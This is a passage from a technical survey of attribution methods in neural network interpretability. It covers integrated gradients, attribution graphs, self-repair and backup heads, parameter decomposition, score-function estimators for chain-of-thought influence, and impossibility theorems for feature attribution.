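| Matryoshka attribution, trained more on small budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 |

A CPR of 6.59 means the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. They show which edges help the model answer correctly, but they would do very badly on CMD because they exaggerate the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it. Integrated gradients was about as good as the best learned method at finding small circuits that give the right answer, and it took no more backward passes.

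Learned attribution had a clearer advantage over gradients in a test on weights. Arora and colleagues looked for the fine-tuning changes that taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. They restored 1% of the weights to their earlier values, chosen either by Matryoshka attribution, which is learned, or by a gradient method that samples random points along the path. On a test of harmful answers, restoring the weights chosen by Matryoshka attribution raised the score from 2.6 to 84.0, while restoring those chosen by the gradient method raised it to 59.5. The gradient method also damaged other abilities more. Instruction-following accuracy fell from 74.7% to 47.5% with the gradient method and to 71.7% with Matryoshka attribution.

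### Attribution graphs

The work described so far measures effects on the model's answer. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, also show how learned features affect one another on a single prompt. The path between two features normally includes three kinds of nonlinear operation: feed-forward blocks, attention weights and normalisation. The method replaces the feed-forward blocks with a network of learned features, so that each feature contains its own nonlinearity. It holds the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed at their values on that prompt.

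Only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers are left between one feature and the input of the next. If a feature adds 2 to the information at one position, and a head gives that position a weight of 0.3, the feature adds 0.6 to the head's output. Doubling the feature doubles that contribution. Because the slope is the same for a change of any size, the gradient gives the direct effect exactly, without errors from saturation or curvature, though only for the simplified network.

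Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out every effect that works by changing which positions a head attends to. Suppose a position carries a value of 4, and a feature raises the head's weight on it from 0.3 to 0.9. The position's contribution to the head's output rises from 1.2 to 3.6, but the graph doesn't show this effect of the feature. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved without explaining why the head attended to that position. Holding the normalisation scale fixed leaves out the way a feature that makes the residual stream longer weakens everything else in it.

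RelP gives some indirect evidence of how much this matters, since it also holds attention weights and normalisation fixed, though it scores effects on the answer. In Arora and colleagues' tests on heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP had an average CPR of 0.72, which rose to 0.85 when they let the gradient pass through the attention weights. Most of the gain came from a few tasks. On the name task, where heads have to find the right name, the score rose from 0.25, no better than random, to 1.41 in GPT-2 small, but fell from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. A related method, AttnLRP, also includes the attention weights in the backward pass but halves the slopes wherever attention multiplies two quantities, and it averaged 1.32. Including the attention weights can therefore recover important components, but the result depends heavily on how the backward pass treats them.

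## What can an exact gradient fail to say about causes?

The slopes in an attribution graph are exact only for a simplified network. Even if we knew every slope in the real network exactly, we could not always tell a component that matters from one that does nothing.

### Components that cover for each other

The two heads in the previous section that could each supply the right answer behave like a and b in y = min(1, a + b), with both at 1. The slope of y with respect to each is zero, and removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers y from 1 to 0. The curvature is also zero, so a second-order correction doesn't help.

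Now suppose the network has a third component, c, with no connection to y. Its slope is also zero, and removing it also has no effect, so neither gradients nor single removals can distinguish b from c. We can tell b and c apart only after removing a, because y then falls one for one with b and still doesn't respond to c. Saturation also produces zero slopes, but patching the saturated component is enough to reveal its effect, whereas here we have to change two components.

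*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. It found that OR gates in the circuit for the name task usually join functions in nearby layers.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models can compensate for damage in a similar way, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect in 2023. When they replaced middle attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's answers to factual prompts. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, although other researchers had suggested that dropout causes this repair.

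Later work suggests that the amount of repair depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied six Pythia models on the name task. They switched off the attention heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at the point where these heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
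| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the metric | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression of the right name before the damage | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The last row explains much of the difference. Some heads lower the score of whichever name the model is about to give. When the retrieval heads stop working, these heads subtract less, which makes up for part of the loss. In the largest model they subtract much less to begin with, so they can make up for less of the loss. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in another model family, OPT, but only for this one circuit. McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model repaired most of the damage on a different task, so size can't be the only factor.

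Whether a gradient accounts for self-repair depends on how the repair works. It does when the repair is proportional to the damage. Suppose a component contributes 10 to the metric, and a later component always subtracts 0.6 times as much, leaving 4. If we remove the first component, the second one's contribution goes from −6 to 0. This looks like a repair of 6, although no backup component has become active. The total slope is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the gradient estimate of the drop in the metric is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is exactly how much it falls.

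Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons' signal. Lines fitted to three steps explained 65 to 91% of the variation at steps left out of the fit, depending on the model.

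The responses levelled off when the researchers pushed the neurons well beyond their natural range, so the response is linear only within that range. They also chose components that write words related to truth or falsehood, and these components may not be typical. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

### Finding the backups

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57.

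Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, slope and single-removal effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these quantities can separate the two. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of removing each head both in the normal model and after the three main heads have been removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The table shows how well several scores identify the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

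| Score | Main heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | present | 0.581 |
| Effect of removing each head | present | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | present | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | present | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | both | 0.938 |
| Growth in removal effect (CoAx) | both | 0.941 |

Removing one head at a time did worse than attribution patching, so the failure isn't specific to gradients. Comparing gradient scores from before and after the damage did almost as well as CoAx, so the gradients contain the information, but only if we measure them in both states.

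Both comparisons require the researcher to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. They also tested whether growth predicts repair for other mechanisms. Its predictions agreed with direct measurements in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the excellent result on the name task may not be typical.

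### Sensitivity and contribution

Let y be the product of three weights, 2, 0.5 and 4. The slope of y with respect to each weight is the product of the other two, so the slopes are 2, 8 and 1. The smallest weight has the largest slope, and in any such product the slopes are inversely proportional to the weights.

Some people conclude from this example that derivatives are a bad guide to a network's mechanism. They argue that if the product represents a path through the network, a large weight should count for more than a small one, and ranking them by derivative reverses that order. In their view, derivatives are useful only for finding small changes that would improve the network.

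The table shows what different changes to each weight do to y, which starts at 4.

| Weight | Slope | Add 0.1 | Add 1% | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +0.2 | +0.04 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | +0.8 | +0.04 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.04 | −4 |

The slopes correctly predict what happens when we add the same small amount to each weight. They don't measure how much of the output each weight is responsible for, so the objection applies to anyone who uses them that way. But none of these interventions supports the claim that larger weights contribute more. Deleting any one weight removes the whole output, and weight times slope gives every weight the same credit, 4.

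These credits add up to 12, three times the output, so they aren't shares of it either. If all three weights increase together from zero, integrated gradients gives each a credit of 4/3, and these add up to the output, 4.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, shows that gradients alone can mislead. Ye trained small transformers with 20 components to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked the components by the size of the gradient for their weights, without multiplying by the weights. The ranking's correlation with the effect of removing each component was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting.

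The gradient overrated some sorting components partly because they were redundant. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Their high gradient rank therefore overstated the effect of removing one alone, but fit their importance as a group.

### Decomposing weights into mechanisms

One research programme began with gradient estimates and later replaced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which tries to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each mechanism has one number for every weight in the network, and the mechanisms must add up to the original weights. Training also favours simple mechanisms and tries to minimise how many the network needs for any one input.

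APD decides which mechanisms an input needs by taking the dot product of each mechanism with the gradient with respect to the weights. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a podcast interview with Filan, Sharkey, one of APD's inventors, calls the result an approximate measure of a mechanism's importance. An exact measure would need a separate run for every combination of mechanisms. After scoring the mechanisms, APD runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones and trains them to reproduce the original output.

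The dot product multiplies weights by slopes, so it avoids the problem of small weights with large slopes. But it can fail for a mechanism that spans several layers. If one mechanism contains all three weights in the product above, its score is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 4 × 1 = 12, but removing it lowers the output by only 4. Redundant mechanisms could also score zero. APD recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but it was very sensitive to its settings and used too much memory for large models.

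In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradient scores, partly because such scores are often poor approximations of causal importance. Their replacement works as follows:

1. Split each weight matrix into many simple pieces.
2. For each piece, train a small network to predict its importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, and run the model.
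4. Train the pieces and the predictions so that the output stays the same, with a penalty for high values of g.

This handles the redundant pair in y = min(1, a + b). If both have importance g = 0, then half the time the random multipliers add up to less than 1, and y falls. To keep y at 1 for every choice of multipliers, the two importances must add up to at least 1. Training still uses gradients to adjust the predictions, but it computes those gradients while several pieces are partly removed.

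Random removal is much weaker when there are many backups. With ten redundant pieces, each able to supply the whole output, the multipliers add up to less than 1 only once in 3.6 million tries. Failures would almost never occur in training, so all ten pieces could wrongly get an importance of 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that searches for the removals that do the most damage. The team used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and changed how the model predicts emotions by editing the pieces by hand. They still use gradients to estimate how the pieces affect one another.

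### Steps without a slope

Some computations choose between options, and a small enough change doesn't affect the choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router scores many blocks of neurons, called experts, and runs only those with the highest scores. Suppose it runs one expert, and A scores 2.0 while B scores 1.9. Raising B's score by 0.2 would switch the computation to B. But if the scores are used only to make the choice, the gradient with respect to B's score is zero. Sparse autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features have the same problem.

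To generate each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible token, samples one and adds it to the text. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a component can affect the answer by changing what the model writes in that chain. If we keep the text fixed and take the gradient of the final answer, we miss this influence.

The score-function estimator, a standard tool in reinforcement learning, gets around the problem by measuring the effect on an average. A small change to a component may leave a particular text unchanged, but it smoothly changes how likely each text is. Let p be the probability of a text and R a number that depends only on the text, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of R is the sum of p × R over all possible texts. The slope of p equals p times the slope of log p, so

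slope of the average R = average of (R × slope of log p).

We can estimate the right-hand side by generating texts, and one backward pass per text gives its value for every component.

For example, suppose a model writes "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise, and R is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The component is the difference between the two logits. The slope of log p is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no", so the estimate from a single text is 0.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is the true slope.

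These estimates can be very noisy. If we add 10 to R in both cases, the true slope stays the same, but the estimates become 2.2 and −8. A relative error of 10% would then take about 65,000 texts instead of 25. Subtracting a typical value of R first removes this part of the noise, but log p is a sum over tokens, and every token adds noise. If each token's term has a standard deviation of 0.4, the total for 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 13. When the effect stays the same size, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to the length of the texts.

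A forum post, *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, proposes combining this estimator with integrated gradients. The researcher would set each connection to a mixture of its original and contrasting values, generate many chains of thought with the altered model, and average the estimates over several mixtures. The scores would include a component's influence through the generated text.

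The author had not implemented the method, so there are no results to judge it by. One reader worried that small changes early in a long chain could have large, unpredictable effects later. The author replied that if the process is chaotic, no method can estimate the effects well. If only the gradient estimates are that noisy, it might work better to generate many chains with and without a component and compare the results. That comparison needs new chains for every component. For example, measuring a change in a 50% success rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points would take about 1,250 chains with the component and 1,250 without it.

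The estimator also works only if choices are random. If a model always picks the most likely token, or a router always picks the highest-scoring option, there are no probabilities to differentiate, and only a finite intervention can measure the effect of a different choice.

### Effects that depend on other values

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that gradient-based scores for one input are misleading because they depend on the values of the other inputs. Their example applies integrated gradients to y = a · b, starting from a = b = 2. The score for a is about 3.5 when the inputs move to a = 3 and b = 5, but about 51 when they move to a = 3 and b = 100, even though a changes by the same amount in both cases.

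They propose an average causal effect instead. We set *a* to a chosen value, average the output over the values of the other inputs, and subtract the same quantity averaged over the whole range of *a*. This describes an input's general effect, but opposite effects can cancel in the average. The larger score in their example also reflects a real difference, because raising *a* by one unit adds 100 to *y* when *b* is 100 and only 5 when *b* is 5.

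Their method assumes that the inputs don't cause one another. Internal components usually do cause one another, because earlier layers determine the values in later ones. In the toy network, where b = a − 1, averaging over b separately would leave out the effect that a has through b. It is better to set an internal component's value, recompute everything downstream, and average over prompts.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

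Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular scores can be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds near a given input. Their theorem has four premises:

- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs.
- The scores are linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
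- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including simple ones made of straight pieces.

Integrated gradients meets the first two conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

Two models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. The first model is a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so we can't predict the direction of the change from the score, though we can from the gradients at x = 1, which are 1 and −1.

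Bilodeau and colleagues prove this advantage in general. For a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does, while complete and linear scores can still fail. In tests on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient did much better on some tabular datasets but was also close to chance on images. The tests covered changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which may be too large for the slope to stay the same.

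The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients usually fails on trained networks. It also assumes that we see only the scores. Someone who can run the model can test it directly, though a guarantee requires many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%, provided the slope never exceeds 1.

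For internal components, the baseline is usually the contrasting prompt. Integrated gradients with all the components moving together is complete and linear, so the theorem applies if we use its scores to predict the effect of a small change. Attribution patching is not complete in general, and dividing its score by the patch difference recovers the slope exactly, as long as that difference isn't zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to attribution patching when we want to predict the effect of a small change.

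If we instead ask what happens at the replacement value, completeness becomes an advantage. For a single component, a complete score equals the patching effect, which was 1 in both models above. Moving x from 1 back to the baseline lowers both models' outputs by 1, but the slope at x = 1 predicts this only for the first model. For the second, it predicts a rise of 1.

Two other impossibility results concern features that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be complete, stable and faithful to the model at the same time. The proof requires many equally good models that rely on different features, so it matters to someone who expects the same ranking after retraining, but not to someone studying one fixed network. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one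 group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the whole group. Group scoring also works for y = min(1, a + b), where the pair has an effect of 1 but neither member has an effect alone.

### The case for local effects

Unlike a finite intervention, a local effect doesn't require us to choose a replacement value. Once we fix the prompt, the metric and the component's units, it has a single value wherever the network is smooth. Local effects also closely predict the result of small changes to a network, like those made at each step of training or fine-tuning. If we change the three weights in the product above by 0.001, −0.001 and 0.001, the slopes predict a change of 0.002 − 0.008 + 0.001 = −0.005, with an error of about 0.000005.

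Most of the failures in this section come from using a local effect to draw conclusions about a larger change, such as removing several components. Computing gradients is fast enough to repeat after removing parts of the network, and doing so revealed GPT-2's backup heads. But removing parts takes the network out of its natural state, so this method loses the main advantage of making only small changes.
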